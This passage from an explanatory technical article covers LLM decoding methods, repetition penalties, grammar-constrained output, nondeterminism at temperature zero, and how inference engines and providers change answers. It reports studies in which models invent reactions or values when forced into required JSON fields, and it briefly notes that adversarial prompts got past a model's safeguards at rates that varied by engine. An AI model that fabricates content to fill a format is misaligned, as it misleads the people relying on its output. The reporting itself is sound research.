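Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast the threshold falls, and ω is its minimum. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards. When the threshold is 0.3, only the most likely token is kept if its probability is at least 0.3, so the rule often behaves like greedy decoding late in a sentence but allows variety at the start.

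Lee and colleagues reported that their sampling method balanced factual accuracy and text quality better than ordinary top-p. They tested it on text-continuation models that lacked the post-training of today's chatbots, and there appears to be no published test of it on a current model. Khanbayov and Kurban's list of about a dozen truncation rules doesn't include the method.

Factual-nucleus sampling would probably help less now. Pan and colleagues found that recall of obscure facts hardly changed between T = 0 and T = 1, and factual-nucleus sampling falls somewhere between those two settings. Position in a sentence is also only a rough guide to where facts occur. A sentence that begins "In 1910" states its date while the sampling threshold is still high.

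### Why the most probable text can be bad text

One response to the trouble caused by unlikely tokens is to look for the most probable text as a whole. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, can miss it. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.3, while another has 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and ends with a total probability of 0.18, although the second leads to 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts at once, extending each and retaining those with the highest total probability.

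Stahlberg and Byrne tested the idea on machine translation in 2019, using a search method that was certain to find the most probable output. For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was an empty one. Each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so longer texts tend to be less probable. A good translation of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a total probability of about 0.012. If the model assigns a probability of 0.02 to stopping immediately, the empty translation is more probable. Ordinary beam search had worked fairly well partly because it failed to find these outputs.

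Holtzman and colleagues found a related problem in open-ended text the same year. Beam search made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, repeat phrases over and over, while human writing regularly included words to which the model assigned low probability. They proposed top-p to keep some of that variety without sampling from the whole tail of unlikely words.

Later comparisons have not found one best decoding method. *Decoding Decoded* (Garces Arias, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods and settings on news and fiction, using automatic measures and human judgements, and found that the best configuration varied with the model and the task. The translation result also suggests that better search can't correct a false statement when the model assigns it a higher probability than the true one, because search looks for the most probable output.

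### How repetition penalties work

Repetition penalties are meant to reduce loops by lowering the logits of tokens that have already appeared. The common version, which Keskar and colleagues introduced in 2019, divides a repeated token's logit by a number such as 1.2. Software usually multiplies negative logits instead, because dividing them would make the token more likely. OpenAI's frequency penalty subtracts more from the logit each time the token appears, while its presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount once the token has appeared.

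Unlike temperature, a repetition penalty can change which token ranks first. Suppose "Canberra" has a logit of 3.0 and "Sydney" 2.0, and the text has already mentioned Canberra. A penalty that divides by 1.2 lowers Canberra's logit to 2.5, so it still ranks first. But if the logits were 23.0 and 22.0, which give the same probabilities before the penalty, Canberra's would fall to 19.2 and Sydney would rank first. The effect of this kind of penalty therefore depends on the size of a model's logits, and a value that works for one model may make another's output worse.

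Accurate text often has to repeat words. A summary of a contract uses the same names and amounts several times, and code repeats variable names exactly. A repetition penalty makes the model more likely to substitute something else each time. Some software also counts tokens in the prompt, so the user's words can trigger the penalty. At least one engine has applied such a penalty by default, with measurable harm.

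### Forcing the output into a format

Programs that use a model's output often need it in a fixed format such as JSON, which arranges information in named fields. A model prompted for JSON may still leave out a bracket. Grammar-constrained decoding prevents this by using a grammar, which defines which texts are valid. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how, at each step, a parser checks the text so far and lists the tokens that could come next. The software then masks all other tokens, meaning it sets their probability to zero, and rescales the probabilities of the listed ones.

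Masking guarantees a valid format if the output runs to completion, but it can distort how often each valid output appears. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Without masking, it would finish an A text validly only 10% of the time and a B text always. The probability of a valid A text is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and that of a valid B text is 0.1, so A should make up 0.09/0.19, or about 47%, of valid outputs. With masking, A makes up 90% of them, because a valid ending is possible after either opening and masking removes neither. Masking then forces the rest of the A text into a valid form to which the model gave a low probability.

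The distortion can be larger. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes five binary digits, with 0 and 1 equally likely at every step. The grammar allows 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. Each of these 17 strings should appear 1/17 of the time, but with masking, 00000 appears half the time.

One exact solution is to let the model generate text without format constraints and discard invalid outputs. This takes about five attempts per valid output in the example with A and B, and could take thousands with a strict format. Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs less computation. It records which openings led to dead ends in earlier samples and lowers their probability, so the results approach the correct distribution as samples accumulate. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead retrains the model with the mask switched on and rewards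 complete outputs, which discourages openings that lead to bad outputs.

Masking can also help. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that rules well matched to the desired code helped a Gemma model with 2 billion weights more than a Qwen model with 32 billion. This makes sense because small models make more formatting mistakes, which the mask can prevent.

### Do format rules make reasoning worse?

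In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues reported that strict formats lowered scores on reasoning tasks, including mathematics and joining the last letters of words. Part of the loss came from the order of the JSON fields. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo put its answer before its reasoning when it wrote JSON, so the reasoning could not affect the answer.

The company .txt, which makes software for structured output, published a rebuttal the same year. It argued that the prompts in the original comparison were not equivalent. When it reran three of the tasks, a small Llama 3 model did slightly better with the format enforced. The company has a commercial interest in that result, but its criticism of the prompts is reasonable. Together, the two experiments suggest that a badly designed format can harm reasoning, but that enforcing a format need not do so if the model has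 room to write out its working before the answer.

### Required fields and invented values

A required field can cause a different kind of error when the information is missing. Suppose a contract gives no end date, and the model would write "not stated" with a probability of 0.95. If the format accepts only dates, masking removes that answer and gives its probability to dates. The methods that correct the distortion can't help, because every valid output contains an invented date.

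*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested whether this happens. Models received a social media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies, and had to say how people had responded. They answered in ordinary text, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, or in JSON whose required fields had no such option. Because the replies were missing, any specific claim about them was a fabrication. The table gives the share of fabricated responses for six of the thirteen models, in most cases from 40 trials.

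| Model | Ordinary text | JSON with a way to abstain | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The clearest evidence that the format matters comes from GPT-5.5, which almost never invented reactions in ordinary text but always did when fields were required. Haiku's rate was 0%, but it refused in prose every time, which a program expecting JSON would treat as a failure. The format explains much less for Sonnet and most of the open-weight models, because they invented reactions nearly every time in ordinary text too.

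The prompt described the format to these models, but no mask enforced it, so GPT-5.5's fabrications came from its trained tendency to follow instructions. Usman also ran five open-weight models with an enforced grammar. They fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials when the sentiment field offered no way to abstain, and in every trial when it did. But all five had already fabricated at least 82% of the time in ordinary text, so these results show little about how masking affects a model that would otherwise abstain. Masking could do the most harm to such a model, but this remains untested.

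A second task suggests that models are more likely to invent answers in fields with a fixed list of options than in free-text fields. Models read a customer support ticket for a call with no transcript, then filled in the customer's mood, complaints and a quotation. GPT-5.5 invented a mood in all 20 trials because it had to pick from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted free text and it could write that none was available. When the ticket included the transcript, all four closed models filled in the fields correctly.

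*PhantomFill* is by one independent researcher and uses posts and tickets generated from templates, so its exact percentages may not carry over to real documents. Other evidence supports its findings less directly. *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Iwanowski and Gahbler in which forced structure led models to list objects that weren't in an image. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that 17% to 31% of values were wrong even for models that followed the format more than 97% of the time. It doesn't compare these results with answers in ordinary text, so the format may not have caused the errors.

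Adding "not stated" to every fixed list is an easy precaution, and it eliminated GPT-5.5's fabrications in both tasks. It did little for most of the open-weight models, so developers should test the form on documents that lack the requested information. An instruction in the prompt is a poor substitute. When fields were required, telling models not to infer the public's mood made no difference for four of the six models Usman tested, including GPT-5.5, though each model had only ten trials.

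## Why can the same model give different answers at temperature zero?

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, though in theory it should always give the same one. This happens because rounding can change the logits slightly when an inference engine adds the same numbers in a different order.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Models store most of their numbers in floating-point formats, which work like scientific notation. Some bits, called the mantissa, hold the digits, and others set the scale. The 32-bit format FP32 has 23 mantissa bits. The 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 take half the memory, but FP16 has only 10 mantissa bits and BF16 only 7. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which FP32 stores as about 1.00012004 and both 16-bit formats round to 1.

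Between 1 and 2, BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Another of their examples adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format:

- Starting with the two small numbers gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is nearer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the result is 1.0078.
- Starting with 1 and 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

In FP32, both orders give the same result. Order can still affect other sums, but the difference is far smaller. For example, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 differ in their last bits.

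A forward pass involves many floating-point sums, and adding the terms in a different order can shift the logits. The chosen token usually stays the same because it is well ahead of the others. But in one of Yuan and colleagues' BF16 examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word. The probabilities in the first run correspond to logits 0.125 apart, which is the spacing between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step would be enough to make them equal.

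In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in two number formats, BF16 and FP16, on the same graphics chip. With TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, 59 of 100 answers to school mathematics problems differed between the formats. At the first token that differed, the top two logits were typically about 0.00001 apart, and in 30 of the 59 cases they were exactly equal. In answers that stayed the same, the typical gap between the top two logits was 5.9. After the first different token, the answers can diverge further.

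### Why the order depends on other users

A graphics chip has many cores working at once. The usual explanation for the differing answers is that these cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues also give this explanation.

In September 2025, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab challenged this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. He reported multiplying the same matrices 1,000 times and getting exactly the same result each time. Some kernels add results in the order they arrive, but a language model's forward pass typically uses none of them. Willison (2025), a programmer who had accepted the usual explanation, called the argument convincing in a blog post with the same title.

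According to Horace He, the answers differ because the batch size changes. When a batch is large, a kernel can have each core add up one request's numbers from start to finish. When the batch is small, that method would leave cores idle, so the kernel may split a sum of 100 numbers into five groups of 20 and then combine the five totals. Each method gives the same result every time, but the two methods can round differently.

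The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The server would produce the same output again if it received the same set of requests, but a user can't see or control other people's requests. Most kernels, on both CPUs and GPUs, aren't batch-invariant, which means the result for one request can change with the size of the batch.

To test this, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, at a temperature of zero. The first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth, were the same in every answer. Then 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. After 1,000 tokens there were 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

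With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. For most operations, these kernels use the same configuration for every batch size. Attention over a long text has to split its sums to run fast, so the attention kernel fixes the size of the pieces. It always splits a cache of 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas an ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 one time and a different number the next.

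The fix made generation slower. A smaller Qwen3 model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the vLLM engine's normal settings and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. Improving the attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than normal. Thinking Machines had not put much work into speed, so these figures probably overstate the eventual slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for the SGLang engine that builds on the same work.

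Repeatable output can also help training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers that an inference engine generated, but the training software may calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In a Thinking Machines experiment, training collapsed partway through without a correction for this mismatch. Making the two calculations identical prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

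### How far test scores can move

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these small differences affect test scores. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on five mathematics and programming tests, using greedy decoding. They ran each model in 12 configurations, combining two types of graphics chip, two or four chips at a time, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the standard deviation of the 12 scores, in percentage points, on two of the tests. The DeepSeek models are reasoning models.

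| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.33 points. If a model had an even chance of solving each problem in each run, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 9.1 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same even chance would give only about 2.2 points. The estimate of 9.15 is also rough because it comes from only 12 scores. The experiment is strong evidence that a single greedy run on a small test can mislead, but it doesn't mean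 that the model's accuracy on a large set of questions would move by 9 points.

Scores also changed much less than the texts did. On MATH500 in BF16, the DeepSeek-Qwen model gave at least two different texts for 99.6% of problems across the 12 configurations, and the texts diverged after about 65 tokens on average. In FP32, the share was 2.2% or 5.8% (the paper gives both figures), and the texts diverged after more than 1,800 tokens on average. On the hardest programming problems, this model's texts still differed in 24% of cases in FP32.

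Reasoning models diverge more, partly because their top two tokens are often close in probability. They also write more, so near-ties have more chances to occur. On AIME in BF16, the standard deviation of answer length averaged about 9,200 tokens per problem for the DeepSeek-Qwen model and about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Random sampling doesn't remove the problem from a single run, but averaging many runs reduces it. At a temperature of 0.7 in BF16, the standard deviation of the DeepSeek-Qwen model's average AIME score across configurations was 1.7 points with 16 runs and 0.4 with 64. With 64 runs in FP32, it was 0.7, higher than in BF16, so rounding was probably no longer the main source of variation. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several sampled runs and reporting error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run.

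### More precise arithmetic

FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 only when they are used in a multiplication. The conversion is exact because FP32 can represent every BF16 number. Storing the weights in BF16 still loses some precision, but that loss is the same in every run. The sums, whose order can vary, are computed in FP32.

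In tests, LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of texts diverged. LayerCast reduces the effect of changes in the order of arithmetic operations, while batch-invariant kernels keep that order the same. This makes LayerCast also useful for comparing results from different chips, where fixing the kernels on one machine would not be enough.

Du and colleagues tried a fix that needs less computation. When the top two logits at a step differ by less than 0.001, their software recalculates the logits in FP32 from the model's final hidden state. The recalculation happened at about 1% of steps and added less than 4% to the running time. With TinyLlama, the share of mathematics answers that were identical in BF16 and FP16 rose from 41% to 63%.

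Recalculating the logits at every step took about 2.5 times as long and raised agreement only to 60%, because it also changed choices where the two formats had agreed. The repair also can't help when earlier layers have already produced clearly different results, as they had in 29 of the 59 diverging answers. It had no benefit when the batch contained eight or more requests, so it wouldn't suit a busy server.

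### How caching and quantization add differences

A server can give different answers to the same request even when no one else is using it. One possible cause is prefix caching, which engines often use to store the intermediate results for a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt starts with the same text. This saves a lot of computation for AI agents, which resend their whole conversation at every step.

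*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested prefix caching with greedy decoding, sending one request at a time so that batch size could not vary. The models worked through 80 agent tasks of about ten requests each. All ten combinations of engine, model and weight format repeated every token exactly when prefix caching was off, but when it was on, answers that used cached results often differed from answers computed from scratch.

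The differences were larger under quantization, which stores or computes a model's numbers with fewer bits. The table shows the share of outputs that differed between cached and recalculated runs for Qwen2.5-7B on the llama.cpp engine. The agent figures are averages over ten random task orders. The mathematics figures come from single requests, with 500 problems for the 4-bit version and 200 for the others.

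| Weights | Agent tasks | School mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 3.5% |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 44.5% |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 45.4% |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 48.0% |

The 16-bit row shows how small differences build up over a task. Few individual answers changed, but an agent makes about ten requests in a row. One changed token can lead to a different action, and the agent then has a different result to respond to.

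Quantization appears to increase divergence mainly by making the numerical differences larger, rather than by creating more near-ties. Near-ties were only about 1.2 times as common in the 3-bit model as in the 16-bit one, but caching changed the gap between the top two logits 4.9 times as much. In another test, the researchers converted the 4-bit weights back into a 16-bit file, which kept their rounded values but used the 16-bit kernels. Divergence fell from 81.9% to 33.4%, close to the 37.5% of the original 16-bit model on the same task orders. The extra divergence therefore came mostly from the arithmetic that llama.cpp uses for quantized weights, and other engines may behave differently.

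llama.cpp also keeps a separate store of whole conversations, which is on by default. When the researchers repeated the agent tasks with prefix caching on and this store active, 31 of 80 tasks came out differently the second time. With the store off, only one did. Turning it off added about 5% to the average time per request, while turning off all prefix caching roughly tripled it. A developer who needs to reproduce a failure could therefore turn off the conversation store and restart the server before each run, at little cost.

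### Proving that an engine is deterministic

Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee repeatable results if caching or splitting a long prompt into chunks changes the arithmetic. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a stricter definition of determinism, which requires every run with the same model, setup, prompt and random state to produce bit-for-bit identical logits, whatever else the server is doing.

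One test of the repeatable-output modes in vLLM and SGLang made 784 comparisons for each model and setup. With Llama 3.1 8B, both vLLM setups and one SGLang setup matched every time. The other SGLang setup gave different logits in 381 of 384 cases depending on whether it processed the text as a prompt or generated it token by token. With Gemma 3 4B, every setup had mismatches in all four kinds of test. A mismatch in the logits doesn't always change the answer, but these modes don't yet guarantee exact repetition for every model.

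Qin and colleagues then built Vosti, an inference engine with a machine-checked proof of determinism. The proof covers the engine's scheduling and caching, and shows that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a given text. It assumes that the compiler and the chip work as expected. In tests on seven models, Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. In simulated agent sessions, it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the normal modes of both vLLM and SGLang. Its guarantee of deterministic output applies only to one setup, so a different chip or number format could give different results. Qin and colleagues point out that determinism doesn't ensure correctness, since an engine that always returned zeros would also be deterministic.

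### Does divergence mean more errors?

Rounding could make a model wrong more often, or it could change which questions the model gets wrong while leaving the total about the same. A study can distinguish the two only by comparing answers to the same questions and counting how many change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. The table shows three such comparisons.

| Comparison (A and B) | Questions | Right only in A | Right only in B |
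|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (A) and FP16 (B), Qwen2.5-3B | 100 | 9 | 10 |
| Without (A) and with (B) Du and colleagues' repair, Qwen2.5-3B | 600 | 34 | 30 |
| Recalculated (A) and cached (B), five model setups | 1,300 | 7 | 13 |

In the comparison of BF16 and FP16, 19% of answers changed between right and wrong, but total accuracy moved only from 27% to 28%. With 100 questions, though, the test could have missed a difference of several points. In the more precise caching comparison, cached answers were 0.46 points more accurate (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 1.15), so any loss of accuracy was probably very small.

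This is what one would expect from rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical change should not systematically favour the false one, so it should correct about as many answers as it spoils. However, an earlier study by Chodavarapu and Xu found that caching consistently shifted accuracy under most of its conditions. *Same Request, Different Answer* suggests that the shift may be real for the models and questions they tested, though their study did not check whether each method repeated its own answers.

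The other experiments don't show whether average accuracy changes. Yuan and colleagues reported standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread, and scores can spread widely around an unchanged average. Thinking Machines compared texts, and Qin and colleagues compared logits.

How often the text changes is also a poor measure of how often correctness changes. When Du and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a set of programming problems in BF16 and FP16, only 26.2% of the answers were identical, but the pass-or-fail result was the same for 97.6% of problems. The share of answers that switch between right and wrong also depends on the model and prompt. It was 19% for Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics but 2% for Llama 3.2 3B, which answered in its normal chat format and was right far more often. Scoring errors can exaggerate the effect. The first scoring program in the caching study made switches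 look about four times as common as they were because it rejected correct answers in unexpected formats.

None of these studies counted invented facts. Du and colleagues found that digits were eight times as common among the changed tokens as among all tokens. Dates and amounts could therefore be especially likely to change, but the tests covered mathematics and code. The closest evidence on fabrication comes from Roig's document tests, where the rates on two identical servers differed by 2.4 points. A gap that large could affect a comparison of two similar models.

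Deterministic inference is therefore worth the overhead for debugging, audits and careful comparisons, but it shouldn't make a model more truthful. If a true and a false answer are nearly tied, a deterministic engine will repeat whichever one its arithmetic produces, so a user who checks the answer by asking again will no longer see any sign of uncertainty.

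## How much do the inference engine and its default settings change the answers?

Even if an engine gives exactly the same answers on every run, another engine running the same weights can give different ones. Rounding causes some of these differences, but the largest ones researchers have traced came from default settings the user may not know about.

### Six programs running the same weights

Pape and colleagues compared five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Ollama and LMDeploy) against a reference, Hugging Face's widely used transformers library. They ran five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion weights on tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), science (GPQA Diamond), programming (LiveCodeBench) and factual recall (SimpleQA Verified). All six programs used greedy decoding, 16-bit weights and the same type of graphics chip. They processed one request at a time, so batch size could not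 affect the results.

The table shows the gap in points between the highest and lowest scores among the six programs, averaged over twelve runs.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 3.19 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 5.14 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 5.71 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
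| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 5.71 | 1.37 |

The gap of 16.60 points, between transformers and Ollama, is unusually large. The DeepSeek model solved 78.47% of the mathematics problems on transformers, and its scores on vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp were all within a quarter of a point of that. It scored 73.54% on LMDeploy and 61.87% on Ollama. Llama 3.1 also did worse on Ollama, losing about ten points, but its scores on the other engines were within half a point of its transformers score.

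The drop in score understates how many answers changed. On Ollama, the DeepSeek model's final answer differed from the reference answer on about 361 of the 1,319 mathematics problems, but its score fell by the equivalent of only 219 problems. The other changes must have offset each other in the score or replaced one wrong answer with another.

The gaps were about as large on a different graphics chip and at a temperature of 0.7. The share of adversarial prompts that got past the DeepSeek model's safeguards also varied by 8.9 points depending on the engine. No engine was reliably the most accurate. The transformers library had the best average rank, but it was the sole top scorer in only 7 of the 20 combinations of model and test.

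### An extra token and a repetition penalty

Input to many models should start with a special token. Pape and colleagues applied each model's chat template themselves, but Ollama still added a start-of-text token, even with the option that should have left the prompt unchanged. LMDeploy did the same with the DeepSeek model. The templates for the affected models already include this token, so the models probably received it twice, a pattern that would have been rare in their training data.

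Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default. Penalizing tokens already used is especially likely to cause errors in worked mathematics solutions, which have to repeat numbers.

The researchers then corrected one default at a time. The table shows how many percentage points each correction added.

| Default removed | Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama's start token | Llama 3.1 8B | +8.34 | +4.55 |
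| Ollama's start token | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | +7.35 | +2.02 |
| LMDeploy's start token | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | +4.70 | 0 |
| Ollama's repetition penalty | Llama 3.1 8B | +1.67 | +2.02 |
| Ollama's repetition penalty | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | +11.67 | +1.52 |

Removing the extra token brought LMDeploy's mathematics score with the DeepSeek model to 78.24%, the same as SGLang and llama.cpp. For Ollama, the gains from the two corrections with this model add up to 19.02 points, more than the 16.60-point gap, so their effects must overlap. Pape and colleagues didn't apply both at once, so we don't know whether Ollama would then match the reference.

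Qwen3 4B's scores barely dropped on Ollama. Its template has no start-of-text token, and removing the penalty changed some of its answers but not its total scores. A user who tried only this model could conclude that the engine makes no difference.

Wrong answers caused by the penalty are a clear case of corruption, because the penalty overrides the model's ranking of the tokens. The user can correct these errors by changing one number. The tests used Ollama 0.13.5, and later versions may have different defaults.

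### Caching, ties and precision

The remaining differences come from how the engines do their arithmetic. When Pape and colleagues switched off prefix caching, the DeepSeek model's science score rose by 3.54 points on Ollama and fell by 0.51 on llama.cpp. Switching off CUDA graphs, which let a graphics chip replay a recorded series of operations, changed science scores by at most 1.52 points.

When two tokens tie for the highest logit, greedy decoding needs a rule for choosing between them. PyTorch, which the transformers library runs on, takes the token with the lower ID, while LMDeploy takes whichever one its parallel kernel happens to select. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule lowered the DeepSeek model's science score by 3.54 points but changed its mathematics score by less than 0.1 points.

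Engines also differ in how precisely they add. Even with 16-bit weights, llama.cpp and Ollama keep the running totals of matrix multiplications in 32 bits. The researchers didn't measure how many points this changes scores by. When they compared the engines' calculations layer by layer, they found small differences that built up across the network, with no single layer responsible.

None of these numerical effects consistently raised or lowered scores, and they were small for a science test with only 198 questions. A difference of 3.54 points is a net change of seven answers. If 40 answers switched between right and wrong at random, the standard deviation of the net change would be about six. The evidence that the extra token and the penalty affect mathematics scores is much stronger, because they changed the results by up to about 150 problems out of 1,319.

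Readers often can't tell whether an engine's defaults affected published results. Pape and colleagues found 9,018 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025 that ran open-weight models. About a quarter offered no code, and only 36% of those papers named the engine.

### Does the engine change factual answers?

On SimpleQA Verified, the engines' scores differed by at most 1.37 points. This suggests that an engine can badly disrupt a calculation while hardly affecting factual recall, although the scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. That would make sense, because a short factual answer gives a repetition penalty little to act on and has few later steps for an early change to affect.

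*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) selects 1,000 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA, removing duplicates and faulty labels and favouring questions that leading models got wrong. Three of the five models that Pape and colleagues tested on these questions scored below 6 on every engine. Llama 3.1 scored between 1.81 and 2.64, too low to lose ten points as it did in mathematics. Its highest score came from Ollama and was about 46% higher than its lowest.

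The two larger Qwen models scored about 23 and 28 on SimpleQA Verified, so their scores had more room to change. Their mathematics scores barely changed, with gaps of 0.09 and 0.38 points, and their gaps on the factual test were larger, at 0.38 and 1.37 points. The apparent contrast between mathematics and factual recall therefore comes from Llama and DeepSeek, which answered too few factual questions correctly for the test to show much harm. The study included no model that was both sensitive to the defaults and good at recalling facts.

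The scoring method also hides changes in fabrication. A grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The final score, called F1, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If c is the share answered correctly and a the share attempted, the formula simplifies to

F1 = 2c / (1 + a)

A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F1 of 0.30. A model that attempts 40% of the questions and gets 21% of the total right has the same F1, because (2 × 0.21)/(1 + 0.40) = 0.30. The first model gives wrong answers to 70% of the questions and the second to 19%. An engine could change how often a model fabricates without changing its F1 if it also changed how often the model was right.

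Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers and may have added some noise. Every score on SimpleQA Verified varied slightly between runs, while most engines repeated their scores exactly on the other three tests.

The results are consistent with a small effect on factual recall, but they don't rule out a larger effect on fabrication. Roig's document tests give some reason for caution, because DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated about twice as often on servers running an older build of vLLM. A better test would use questions the models can often answer, and would report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for each engine.

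### One model from many companies

Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, and each chooses its own engine, number format, chat template and default settings. Some may store the weights with fewer bits to save money. In August 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compared companies that hosted OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Willison (2025) reports in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that the scores varied most on a mathematics contest. Each of those scores was an average of 32 runs, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain large gaps.

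*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) had already introduced a statistical test for such differences. An auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the company's service, and collects several answers from each. The test measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token or character. If the copy and the service run the same model with the same settings, answers from different sources should be about as similar as answers from the same source.

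For a one-word answer, suppose the trusted copy says "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%, while the service says them 90% and 10% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two from the service match with probability 0.82. One answer from each matches with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The test adds the first two figures and subtracts twice the third:

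0.58 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08

If the service and the trusted copy gave the same mix of answers, the distance between them would be zero. Small samples rarely give exactly zero, so the auditor also measures the distance between many pairs of samples from the trusted copy. The test flags the service if its distance is larger than nearly all of these.

In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a change such as coarser quantization or a hidden watermark. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic.

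Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and the test flagged 11 of the services. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Those services and models are now old, so the results are little help in choosing a company today. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The researchers disclose this and say that none of the companies saw the work before publication.

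A flagged service doesn't necessarily make more mistakes. On programming tasks, the measured distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. The paper also prints continuations of a passage about a book of interviews, three from Meta's weights and three from Perplexity's service. Two of those from Meta's weights gave different publication details, "Pocket Books, 1981" and "St. Martin's Press, 1990", and the third gave none. All three from Perplexity's service gave "St. Martin's Press, 1988". If the two from Meta's weights describe the same edition, at least one is wrong, and the repetition doesn't show that Perplexity's version is right.

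Later tests use other signals. One by Zhu and colleagues, described in *DiFR* (2025), ranks a service's answer among about 100 answers from a local copy of the model. If the models match, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model calls instead of the wording of its answers.

### A developer checks its own resellers

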